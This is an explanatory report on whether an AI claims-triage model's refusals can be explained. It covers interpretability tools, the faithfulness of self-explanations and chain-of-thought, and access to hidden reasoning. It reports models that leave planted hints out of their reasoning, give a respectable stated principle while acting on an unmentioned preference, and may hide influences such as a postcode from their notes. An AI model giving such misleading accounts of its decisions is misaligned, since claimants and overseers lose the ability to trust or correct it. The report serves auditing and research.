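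The result is a graph with features as points and contributions as arrows. For the refused claim, the arrows might lead from "slow drip" in the invoice through "gradual damage" and "exclusion applies" to "refuse". The analyst removes the weak arrows, groups similar features and treats what is left as a hypothesis. To test it, the analyst suppresses "gradual damage" in the original model and checks whether the model still recommends refusal.

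In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one case, the model added 36 and 59, and the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. That explanation is plausible and the arithmetic is correct, but it does not match the computation in the graph. One likely reason is that the model learned to explain sums from texts that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them.

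Addition is a favourable case because the prompt is very short, the answer is short and anyone can check the result. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, and even a successful graph captured only part of the computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's account of the work, reports that a person needed a few hours to analyse a prompt of some tens of words, whereas a claim file can run to thousands of words.

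The early graphs also took the attention patterns as given. For such a file, they could show what the model did with the invoice but not why it drew on the invoice more than on the claimant's account. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds a way of tracing attention back to the features that caused it. The post describes this as a significant improvement and lists many open questions.

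### What the tools can explain in late 2026, and at what cost

When *Understanding AI from the Inside* appeared in November 2026, researchers had many more tools but still no complete account of a large model's behaviour. The review reports that a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. The rest may include unusual cases, which are often the source of complaints.

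Most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time, which is awkward for a model that writes a long reasoning text before it answers. A graph for the word "refuse" might trace the word mainly to the text just before it, and the analyst would then need more graphs to explain that text.

The replacement also resembles the original less closely than its exact match on a single prompt suggests. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with its replacement parts but without the adjustments they add for each prompt, its most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. The review warns that a replacement may produce the same output through a different mechanism, so the analyst could find one that the original does not have.

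Even an explanation that survives careful testing may turn out to be incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how small networks learn a type of algebra called group operations. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed one that covers both. These networks were far simpler than any that could read an insurance claim. The review advises treating such findings as the best explanation that the current evidence supports.

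Computing costs are substantial but not prohibitive for a mid-sized model. Training the replacement parts for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters, takes roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. That is about $11,500 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour, and the analyst can reuse the result for any number of prompts. But the replacement grows with the square of the model's width and roughly the square of its depth, so doubling both makes it about 15 times as large. The review describes the cost for the largest models as intractable. A vendor that moved to a new model would also need to train a new replacement.

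Skilled labour may be the tighter limit on this analysis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls its shortage the field's most pressing challenge, since a large model has far too many features for people to examine by hand. Language models now write many of the feature labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that a model with a systematic blind spot will repeat the same mistake across every feature it labels, and recommends that experts check a random sample.

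### Checking an explanation

Researchers have no agreed standard for validating these explanations. The review complains that papers often present selected examples, leave out failures and skip comparisons with simpler methods. It proposes judging every result on five dimensions. For an analyst who claims that signs of a gradual leak led the model to refuse, they would work as follows:

| Dimension | What the analyst would have to show |
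|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | The influence that the method assigns to the leak features matches the change in the output when the analyst alters them |
| Completeness | The leak features account for most of the refusal score |
| Stability | A different random start or a reworded invoice leads to the same explanation |
| Causal validity | The leak features are necessary and sufficient for the refusal, and altering them has little effect on unrelated decisions |
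| Human interpretability | Claims handlers who have read the explanation predict the model's decisions on new claims better than those who have not |

The review gives formulas for necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the refusal score is 0.80 and falls to 0.20 when the analyst replaces the leak features' activations with neutral values. Necessity is then 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. If the analyst instead keeps the leak features, neutralises everything else and gets a score of 0.56, sufficiency is 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. Low necessity would not prove that the leak features were irrelevant, because large models often have several routes to the same output, and another route may take over when one fails.

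Showing that something played no part is harder still. An insurer worried about discrimination would want to know that the postcode did not affect the refusal, but the analyst can say only that no such influence appeared in the parts of the model that the analysis covered. The review recommends stating that coverage in the finding itself, for example by limiting the finding to the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores. Changing the postcode and rerunning the insurance claim is more direct and takes less work, although it tests only the postcodes tried.

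### Models that read activations

Some researchers try to translate activations directly into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed the Jacobian lens, which uses many prompts to estimate how a change in one layer usually affects the final layer. It then lists the words that the current activations are likely to promote later in the output. If "gradual" appeared on the list before the triage model had written anything, that would be a useful clue. The lens works best in the middle of a model, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 means about 38–92% of its depth. It also reads only one token at a time, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express.

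A more ambitious approach is to train a separate model, the explainer, to answer questions about the activations of a target model. In LatentQA, researchers give the target an instruction, such as to reply with triumphant hubris, and record its activations. They pair the recording with a question about how the assistant will respond and the correct answer. After training on many such examples, the explainer can answer questions in ordinary language about activations it has never seen. The explainer usually starts as a copy of the target, which tends to work better than starting from another model. Some researchers instead train a model to report on itself.

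An insurer could ask such an explainer its question in plain English and get a fluent answer, but it would be hard to know where the answer came from. Activations contain much information about the text that produced them, so the explainer may reconstruct the claim file and then guess why someone would refuse the claim. The guess would sound much like a claims handler's but would reveal nothing about how this model decided.

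According to the review, such shortcuts are severe and widespread in existing explainers. Li and colleagues (2026) showed that a system with no access to the target's internals can pass the standard tests. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading activations and asked them to predict how a model would behave in different circumstances. They did no better than agents with only the transcript. Later explainers are trained on more varied examples, which may help. For now, their answers are leads for an analyst to check by intervening in the model.

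### Who can run which tool

The tools differ sharply in the access they need, and few parties to the insurer's contract have that access.

| Tool | What it requires | Who could use it on the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning edited claims, including to estimate Shapley values | The claim file and permission to send requests | The vendor, or the insurer if the vendor accepts test claims |
| Probes and the Jacobian lens | The claim file and the model's activations | The developer, or a vendor that runs an open model itself |
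| Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs | The same, plus extra networks trained for that model | The same parties, if they have the staff and the computing power |
| Activation-reading explainers | The same, plus an explainer trained for that model | The same parties, with the means to check its answers |

A vendor that rents its model cannot run any of the internal methods, because it only sends and receives text while the activations stay on the developer's or the host's machines. The developer has the parameters but ordinarily not the claim file. For an internal analysis of this refusal, the vendor would have to send the developer the claimant's personal documents and its own system prompt, and the developer would have to agree to do the work on a version of the model that it still keeps.

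A vendor that runs an open model can bring the file and the parameters together itself. It may not need to train its own sparse autoencoders, because researchers have published them for several open models, including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. If the vendor has trained its copy further on old insurance claims, it must first check that the published features still describe that copy.

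## How far a model's own explanation can be believed

A vendor that cannot inspect how its model works can still ask the model to explain a decision. It sends back the claim file with the recommendation to refuse, asks why, and within seconds gets a clear paragraph about slow drips and policy wording. That paragraph is a self-explanation, as is the note about a gradual leak that came with the original recommendation. Neither requires access to the model's parameters, and any claims handler can read both.

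### Why the answer is not a readout

The model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, one token at a time, and no step checks it against the computation that led to the refusal. The intermediate numbers from that computation are gone by the time the insurer complains, so the model rereads the file and the recommendation and computes new ones. If the vendor still runs the same version, the new numbers will largely match the old ones and may hold traces of what drove the decision, but the model can write a convincing explanation without using those traces. If the vendor swapped in a human handler's recommendation, the model would probably explain it just as fluently.

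In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues conclude from this lack of access that genuine introspection is unlikely. They add that asking a model for an explanation can change its decision. If a vendor starts asking the model for explanatory notes in the second year of the contract, the recommendations may therefore change too.

It also matters whether the model writes the explanation before or after its answer. A doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sets out the two arrangements as probabilities. For the claim, with the bar meaning "given", they are:

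Answer first: P(answer | file), then P(explanation | file, answer)

Explanation first: P(explanation | file), then P(answer | file, explanation)

If the service writes "refuse" before it writes the note, the note cannot have influenced the recommendation. Reasoning text comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. But the model still has the file when it writes the answer, so it can also draw on the file directly, in ways the reasoning text leaves out.

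*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) sets four conditions for calling reasoning text a faithful explanation. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is less strict, because the model's actual reasoning may have been bad. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter. In another, the model still answers 12 when the step "144 = 12 × 12" is missing from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12.

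Barez and colleagues trace these gaps to the way the models compute. A model can follow several routes to an answer at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added two numbers, but an explanation written as a sequence of sentences describes at most one of them. The researchers acknowledge that much of the evidence for this account comes from small models.

### Hints that the explanation left out

Researchers first measured the problem by planting an influence in the prompt and checking whether it appeared in the model's explanation. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question. As Barez and colleagues recount, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the pattern never appeared in the explanations. The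 explanations gave reasons for whatever answer the model had picked, even when it was wrong.

Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write long reasoning text. It added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question and, when the model followed the hint, checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to see what happened inside a model when they gave it a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

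Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because a short text cannot mention everything that influenced such a large computation. When they repeated the hint test on three small open models, at least 80% of the texts left out the hint, in line with earlier results. They then replaced each of those texts with three dots. In the most favourable setting, this changed the answer 60% of the time, so those texts had affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

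They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the text. Suppose someone adds a line to the claim file saying that a senior handler favours refusal:

| Does the file contain the hint? | Reasoning text that the model receives | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No | The text it wrote without the hint | 0.30 |
| Yes | The text it wrote without the hint | 0.45 |
| No | The text it wrote with the hint | 0.55 |

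The direct effect of the hint is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning text, is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. The hint therefore had more influence through the text than directly, even if the text never mentioned the senior handler. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three small models when the hint was a professor's opinion.

The paper's other main result is weaker. For one model, the chance that at least one reasoning text mentioned the professor's hint rose to about 90% when 16 texts were drawn for the same question. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its texts would score about as high, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. A language model also judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine.

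For the insurer, an incomplete note can do as much harm as a false one. If the leak and the postcode both made the model more likely to refuse, a note that mentions only the leak gives a real factor but leaves out the one that matters most in a discrimination complaint.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

Planted hints sway newer models less often, so hint tests reveal less about them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, look instead at what explanations get right. A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases.

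In each of their tests, a model receives a short description of a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, then gives an answer and explains it. The researchers then choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in no more than two features, such as age. A separate model, the predictor, receives both descriptions and the first answer. It predicts the original model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The original model then answers for the new patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

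The score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76, the NSG is 0.06/0.30 = 0.20, so they have removed a fifth of its errors. The same six-point gain from 0.90 to 0.96 would give a higher NSG of 0.60, because it would remove 60% of the errors. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

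Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors, and explanations helped them predict the answers of all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%.

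Even perfect explanations could not have brought all the scores to 100%, because a model whose answers vary between runs is not fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have scored 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, which happened in 5–15% of cases. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and about 7% for leading models, including 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

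One such case was a moral dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing straight would kill the women. On the stated principle the car should still go straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. In both versions, the choice fit a preference for saving the women, which the explanation did not mention. Nobody could have seen this from the first answer alone, because the stated principle was respectable and fit the choice.

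### Acting on the stated reason

Suppose the reason for refusal in the note had instead been that the file did not show when the leak began. The insurer could add a plumber's statement giving that date and run the claim again. If the recommendation did not change, the insurer would have reason to doubt the note.

Rastogi's September 2026 paper, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with questions about films and people. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was given short profiles of six candidates and asked which of two films had the director who died later. It picked one film and explained that it had ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new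 sentence. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was about Chilean football, and also when either sentence was added to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned.

Results across all the questions were mixed. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions with four candidates. On 25 of about 380 questions, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate and an irrelevant sentence did not. On seven, only the irrelevant sentence did. This difference (odds ratio 25/7 = 3.57) remained significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons. The same comparison was not significant with six candidates, or with three other models.

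The strongest effect was unrelated to the stated reason. In Rastogi's tests with six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile changed the choice on 36 questions where adding it elsewhere did not. The reverse happened on only nine. The rejected candidate is often the runner-up, so any change to that profile may be enough to change the choice. An insurer that added the plumber's statement and saw the recommendation change would also need to try adding an irrelevant document.

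Rastogi tested only small, open models, with three to 14 billion parameters, and the study does not establish whether the stated reason caused the original choice. Whatever caused it, about 32% of the specific complaints concerned a fact that the profile did contain. A claims handler can catch this kind of error by reading the file.

A model can also propose the change itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026), ten open models classified film reviews and pairs of sentences that might or might not follow from each other. Each model then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and classified the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

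This trend cannot continue for long, since the rate cannot exceed 100%. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations improved with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but they saw no clear trend among commercial models. A vendor that moves to a larger model therefore cannot assume its explanations will become more faithful.

The wording of the request also affected the results. When Kalyvas and colleagues told a model to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful. A vendor that refines its prompt until handlers like the notes could make the notes less faithful in the same way without noticing, because the handlers see only the text of the notes.

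### What the dispute over faithfulness is about

Barez and colleagues first argued in July 2025 that reasoning text is not a sufficient explanation by itself, and that anyone who relies on it as one should test it and report the results. This claim is narrower than their title, which suggests that reasoning text explains nothing. They still recommend reasoning text for communication and for monitoring models, but they are concerned that people skip the tests. In a sample of 1,000 research papers that used reasoning text, they found that 21.7% had built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text was faithful. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 had done so.

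Mayne and colleagues are more hopeful, but the two positions are compatible, because self-explanations can be informative on average and still leave out a decisive factor in a particular case. The average matters to an insurer forecasting how the service will treat next month's claims. When a claimant asks about one refusal, the insurer needs to know whether this note meets Barez and colleagues' conditions, and an NSG of 30% does not show that it does.

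Herrewijnen and colleagues question the tests used to check explanations. Many of these tests change the input and compare the outputs, which assumes that a model treats similar inputs alike and that each part of the input contributes separately. Language models often violate both assumptions. Removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may keep giving the same answer from stored knowledge after the relevant words are removed. Answers also vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence.

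These objections weaken some tests more than others. Random deletions can produce text unlike anything the model normally receives, while Mayne and colleagues used real records. They also estimated the effect of inconsistent answers for two models and got similar results with differently worded prompts. The deeper problem, which affects every test, is that researchers have no true explanation to compare the model's with. When Sun trained models to do better on one faithfulness test, their scores on others did not consistently improve. Sun concludes that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness and are not interchangeable. The insurer would therefore have learned very little from a vendor's "faithfulness score" unless the vendor named the test.

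Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. This suits part of the insurer's work, since a handler can check a stated ground, such as a gradual leak, against the file. But the explanation must still be faithful, because they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They cite evidence that people often find self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong, so the handler may check less carefully than the proposal requires. The insurer is also asking why the service recommended refusal, and a good argument for refusing the claim does not answer that.

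### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

One argument for self-explanations is that a model might have information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the three best models in each family.

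| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was better than one written by another model, even a stronger one. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But the advantage is small, since about nine-tenths of the gain remained when a model with no access to the original computation wrote the explanation. This does not make the original explanations false, because the models may have learned similar criteria from similar data. It does suggest that most of the explanations' value comes from giving a sensible account of why a model might give that answer, which the vendor could get from any good model.

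Training can widen the gap between how well a model predicts its own behavior and how well another model predicts it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model, on multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. A copy of the model trained to predict the result got the whole prediction right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a Llama model given the same training. Without training, Qwen3-8B managed only 9% and rarely predicted that its answer would change.

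Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they altered numbers inside the model and asked what it would then answer. The copy was right 64% of the time and the Llama model 54%. These results show that a model can learn to report what influences its answers, but also that an untrained model's report may be worth little. A vendor that only adds "explain your recommendation" to its prompt has not trained the model to give such reports. Li and colleagues warn that people should always check these reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

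*Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) re-examines earlier claims that models can observe their own internal states. It sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on something that the input alone does not reveal, and the model must represent its own states as states, in the way that a person can notice that an answer was a guess.

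In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, then asked the model to predict each sentence's group. The model did well, and the researchers took this as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations of the words before the model had processed them in context. The classifier did about as well as the model, so the task did not require access to internal states.

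In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic altered a model's activations to push it towards a concept and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept, with wording such as "You are obsessed with X". Two of the open models that could detect real alterations often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When Singh and colleagues offered a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, the models still could not reliably distinguish it from altered activations. They seem to have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

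Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not claim that models lack it. Their work does not refute Li and colleagues, because Singh and colleagues deliberately excluded models trained for the task. A model that reliably reported "I would have recommended payment with a different postcode" would be useful to the insurer even if it did so without introspection in the strong sense, and the vendor could check the report by changing the postcode.

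### What a 7% rate would mean for the insurer

If the service attaches a note to each of 10,000 refusals a year and 7% of the notes are highly misleading in Mayne and colleagues' sense, that makes 700 such notes a year, or 3,500 over the contract. Nothing on the page distinguishes them from the rest. Even if the refusals are correct, a misleading note does harm when someone uses it to work out what would have changed the result. For example, a claimant might read that the date of the leak was the problem, pay a plumber to confirm the date and receive the same recommendation again.

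The insurer might also read a batch of notes to learn what rule the service follows. If each note has a 7% chance of being misleading and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one note in a batch of 20 is misleading is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. A pattern that recurs across many notes is safer evidence than any single note, provided the notes are not all misleading in the same way. For example, if the model uses the postcode but consistently leaves it out of the notes, reading more of them will not reveal the omission.

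An overall rate can also hide large differences between claims. Suppose 9,000 of the refusals are routine and 5% of their notes are misleading, while the other 1,000 are unusual and 25% of their notes are misleading. The total is 450 + 250 = 700, which is still 7%. If complaints come mostly from the unusual claims, the share of misleading notes among the complaints the insurer receives will be well above 7%.

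Mayne and colleagues found large differences between subjects. Averaged across the models, the NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. The NSG for household claims could fall between these figures or outside them. Factual questions about the source of a leak may resemble the medical cases, but a refusal can also depend on whether the claimant took reasonable care of the property, which calls for judgement.

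The test cases were also much simpler than a claim. Each was a few lines of text made from a table, with ages and amounts sorted into ranges, and the model answered yes or no. The related case differed in one or two known features. A claim file has photographs, invoices and the claimant's account, and two claims for water damage can differ in dozens of ways that nobody has listed. Mayne and colleagues say extending NSG to free-text answers is an open problem. They describe NSG as an average-case measure that may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

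Mayne and colleagues tested general-purpose models that had no clear reason to misreport how they decided. They found little sign that the models were hiding social bias. In the income task, changes in education and occupation were associated with more misleading explanations, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. The triage service may be different, because the vendor has added its own system prompt and may have trained the model on past refusal letters. Those letters give the grounds the insurer was willing to put in writing. A model trained to imitate them would learn to cite accepted policy exclusions, whether or not those exclusions had led to its recommendation.

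## What a vendor can truthfully say about its model's reasoning

The vendor still has to answer the insurer's question. It has the claim file, the recommendation and a note about a gradual leak that may or may not match what the model did. It can reply honestly, but each statement in the reply needs its own evidence, which is much easier to get for some statements than for others.

### Records, rates, counterfactuals and reasons

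A record shows that a specific version of the model received a specific input and returned a specific output. A rate is how often something happens on a named test. A counterfactual describes a change in the output when part of the input changes, and is tested by rerunning the model with the changed input. A reason explains why the service refused a claim.

| Statement about the refused claim | Evidence it needs | Can the developer support it? | Can a vendor that rents the model support it? |
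|---|---|---|---|
| Record: "This version received this file and returned 'refuse'" | A log made at the time | Only while it keeps the traffic, ordinarily up to 30 days, and not if a host shuts it out | Yes, if it kept its own log |
| Rate: "Handlers disagreed with 12 of 400 refusals" | A described sample, a definition of error and a count | For its own general tests | Yes, with the insurer's help |
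| Counterfactual: "Without the postcode, the service usually refers this claim to a handler" | Repeated runs of both files on the same version | Yes, if it receives the file and the system prompt | Yes, while that version is still available |
| Reason: "The service refused because it judged the leak to be gradual" | An account of the computation, tested by altering the model's internal numbers | In part, for some outputs, at high cost | No |

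A vendor can also overstate what its records show. Its log shows the text it sent, but the model may have received more, because the developer or the host can add instructions. The log also gives the model's name. Some names always refer to one fixed version, but a name such as "latest" refers to whatever the developer currently offers. The insurer can't easily check the name. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, lists a deployer lying about which model it is running among the threats such rules would face. A careful vendor would therefore write "we sent this text to a model under this name and received this answer".

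An error rate means little unless the vendor gives the number of cases, how it chose them and who decided what counted as an error. Suppose the insurer's senior handlers decide 400 randomly chosen refusals again, without seeing the recommendations, and disagree with 12. The error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. The developer also publishes rates, but its tests won't have included household claims under this vendor's system prompt, so the vendor can't truthfully quote those rates as its own.

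Even a sound error rate is an average over a group. Twelve errors in 400 refusals is a rate of 3%. But if 40 of those refusals depended on when the damage began, and eight of the errors were among them, the rate is 20% for those 40 and about 1% for the other 360. The refused claim belongs with the 40, so the 3% figure would be true but would mislead the insurer about that claim.

A claim that something never happens is also a claim about a rate. Suppose the vendor removes the postcode from 300 randomly chosen refusals and the recommendation never changes. When *n* independent tests find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 1% here. In a service that refuses 10,000 claims a year, up to about 100 of those refusals could still depend on the postcode. The vendor can truthfully say that it found no such cases in 300 refusals, but this doesn't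 establish that the service does not use postcodes.

A counterfactual, which describes how the model's output changes when its input changes, is the most informative statement about a single insurance claim that a vendor renting its model can support. Suppose the vendor runs the claim file 100 times with the postcode and 100 times without it, and the model refuses the claim 80 times with it and 30 times without it. The difference is 50 percentage points, give or take about 12. The vendor must say what it removed, because the postcode can also appear in the plumber's letterhead or in a photograph of an envelope. A blank field may itself affect the model, so replacing the postcode with several others is a useful second test.

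If the service refuses a claim much less often without the invoice, the vendor can fairly say that the service refused partly because of the invoice. People often treat this counterfactual as the reason for the refusal, but it only identifies an input that made a difference. It doesn't show what the model inferred from the invoice. The insurer has to defend the ground for refusal to the claimant, such as that the leak was gradual.

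Counterfactual tests can also miss a cause. Suppose the invoice and the claimant's own account both mention a slow drip. Removing either one leaves the refusal score at 0.8, while removing both lowers it to 0.1. The vendor could truthfully report that the refusal did not depend on the invoice and did not depend on the claimant's account, but an insurer would probably conclude from this that the drip had played no part. A vendor that tests parts of a file one at a time should therefore also test combinations of parts with similar content.

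A developer that analysed the model's internals might get closer to a reason. For example, it could report that neutralising the features associated with gradual damage made refusal much less likely. That would be a partial reason, limited to the parts of the model that the analysis covered. The vendor could pass this reason on, but only if it also stated that limit.

### What displayed "thinking" amounts to

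Many AI products show a panel labelled "thinking" or "reasoning" beside the answer. If the panel shows the original reasoning text, it is a record of what the model wrote before it answered. If it shows a summary, it records only how that text was condensed, usually by another model. A handler who reads sentences about invoices and exclusions there will naturally take them as the reason for the recommendation, but the panel doesn't establish that they are.

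The three leading American developers mostly provide summaries. In their guides for programmers, the arrangements are as follows:

| Developer | Returned unless the vendor asks | Available on request | The original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, newer models | Nothing readable | A summary written by a different model | Encrypted copy only |
| OpenAI | Nothing readable | A summary | Encrypted copy only |
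| Google | Nothing readable | A "thought summary" | Not shown; an encrypted "thought signature" carries the context forward |

A vendor that wants the full text of a model's reasoning can use an open model instead. DeepSeek's service returns R1's reasoning text, and anyone running OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, can read theirs. OpenAI advised programmers not to show that text directly to users, since it can contain false or harmful material.

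A customer's access to a model's reasoning can change during a contract. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed the full reasoning text, with a warning that the text might not represent what was happening inside the model. With Claude 4, three months later, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense the longest reasoning texts, which it said was needed in about 5% of cases. Newer Claude models return no readable reasoning by default. An insurer that signed in early 2025 because it could read the full reasoning could have lost that access partway through its contract.

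Developers have several reasons for withholding the reasoning text. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model of this type, in September 2024, its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model. Hiding the text from customers helps with monitoring because it removes a motive for the developer to train the text to look polite and sensible. Text trained to look good is less useful to anyone checking for faults.

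*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses other reasons for withholding a model's raw reasoning text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman, who are associated with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, accept these concerns as legitimate and recommend access only for qualified outsiders such as governments, accredited researchers and independent evaluators. Developers have already shared raw reasoning text with the evaluation organisation METR under agreed terms. A household insurer would not qualify for access and could at most ask the vendor whether an evaluator has examined the model.

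A summary can lose the details that matter most in a complaint. Suppose the triage model's reasoning text ran:

> The invoice mentions a slow drip, which could have lasted days or months. Many leak claims come from this postcode. Gradual damage is excluded. I could refer the claim to a handler, but I will refuse it.

A fair summary might be:

> Reviewed the invoice and the policy, and identified gradual damage as an exclusion.

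The summary is true, but it leaves out the postcode, the option of a human handler and the doubt about how long the leak lasted. A summariser may also add a connection the model never made, for instance by writing "therefore" between two separate remarks.

Summaries can leave out influences on a decision that the reasoning text mentions, and the reasoning text is itself incomplete. Suppose the postcode influenced 1,000 refusals, the reasoning text mentioned it in 400 of them, and the summaries kept 60% of those mentions. A reader of the summaries would find the postcode in 240 cases and miss it in 760. In any one of those 760 cases, the reader could not tell whether the model or the summariser had left it out.

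Even the full reasoning text may need interpreting. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on a misbehaving agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). In the report, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from the reasoning text. Davies and Bearman presume that readers would have found the extracts alone hard to follow. A vendor that received such text would have to translate it for the insurer, and the translation could also change its meaning.

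### What developers have admitted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He gave the example of a model summarising a financial document, a task a customer might outsource, and said that nobody can say precisely why the model chose certain words or made a mistake. He also noted that the law keeps such models out of some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

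Amodei also set a target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay doesn't define "most" or "problems" precisely enough for an outsider to check whether Anthropic has met the target, and the limits of current tools suggest that the field has some way to go. Amodei compared the goal to a medical scan. If such a scan worked, a vendor could tell the insurer how many models it had examined and what share of the known faults it had found, but a clean scan would not explain why the service refused a particular claim.

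Anthropic made further admissions in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which became public on 26 October 2026. It warned investors that its models are becoming harder to monitor and might work faster than human reviewers can check, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that as the models' abilities improve, the company's ability to measure their alignment, roughly whether they pursue the goals it intends, "may decline as a result". Anthropic added that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Developers' rates come from such research, so the warning also applies to the quality of future rates.

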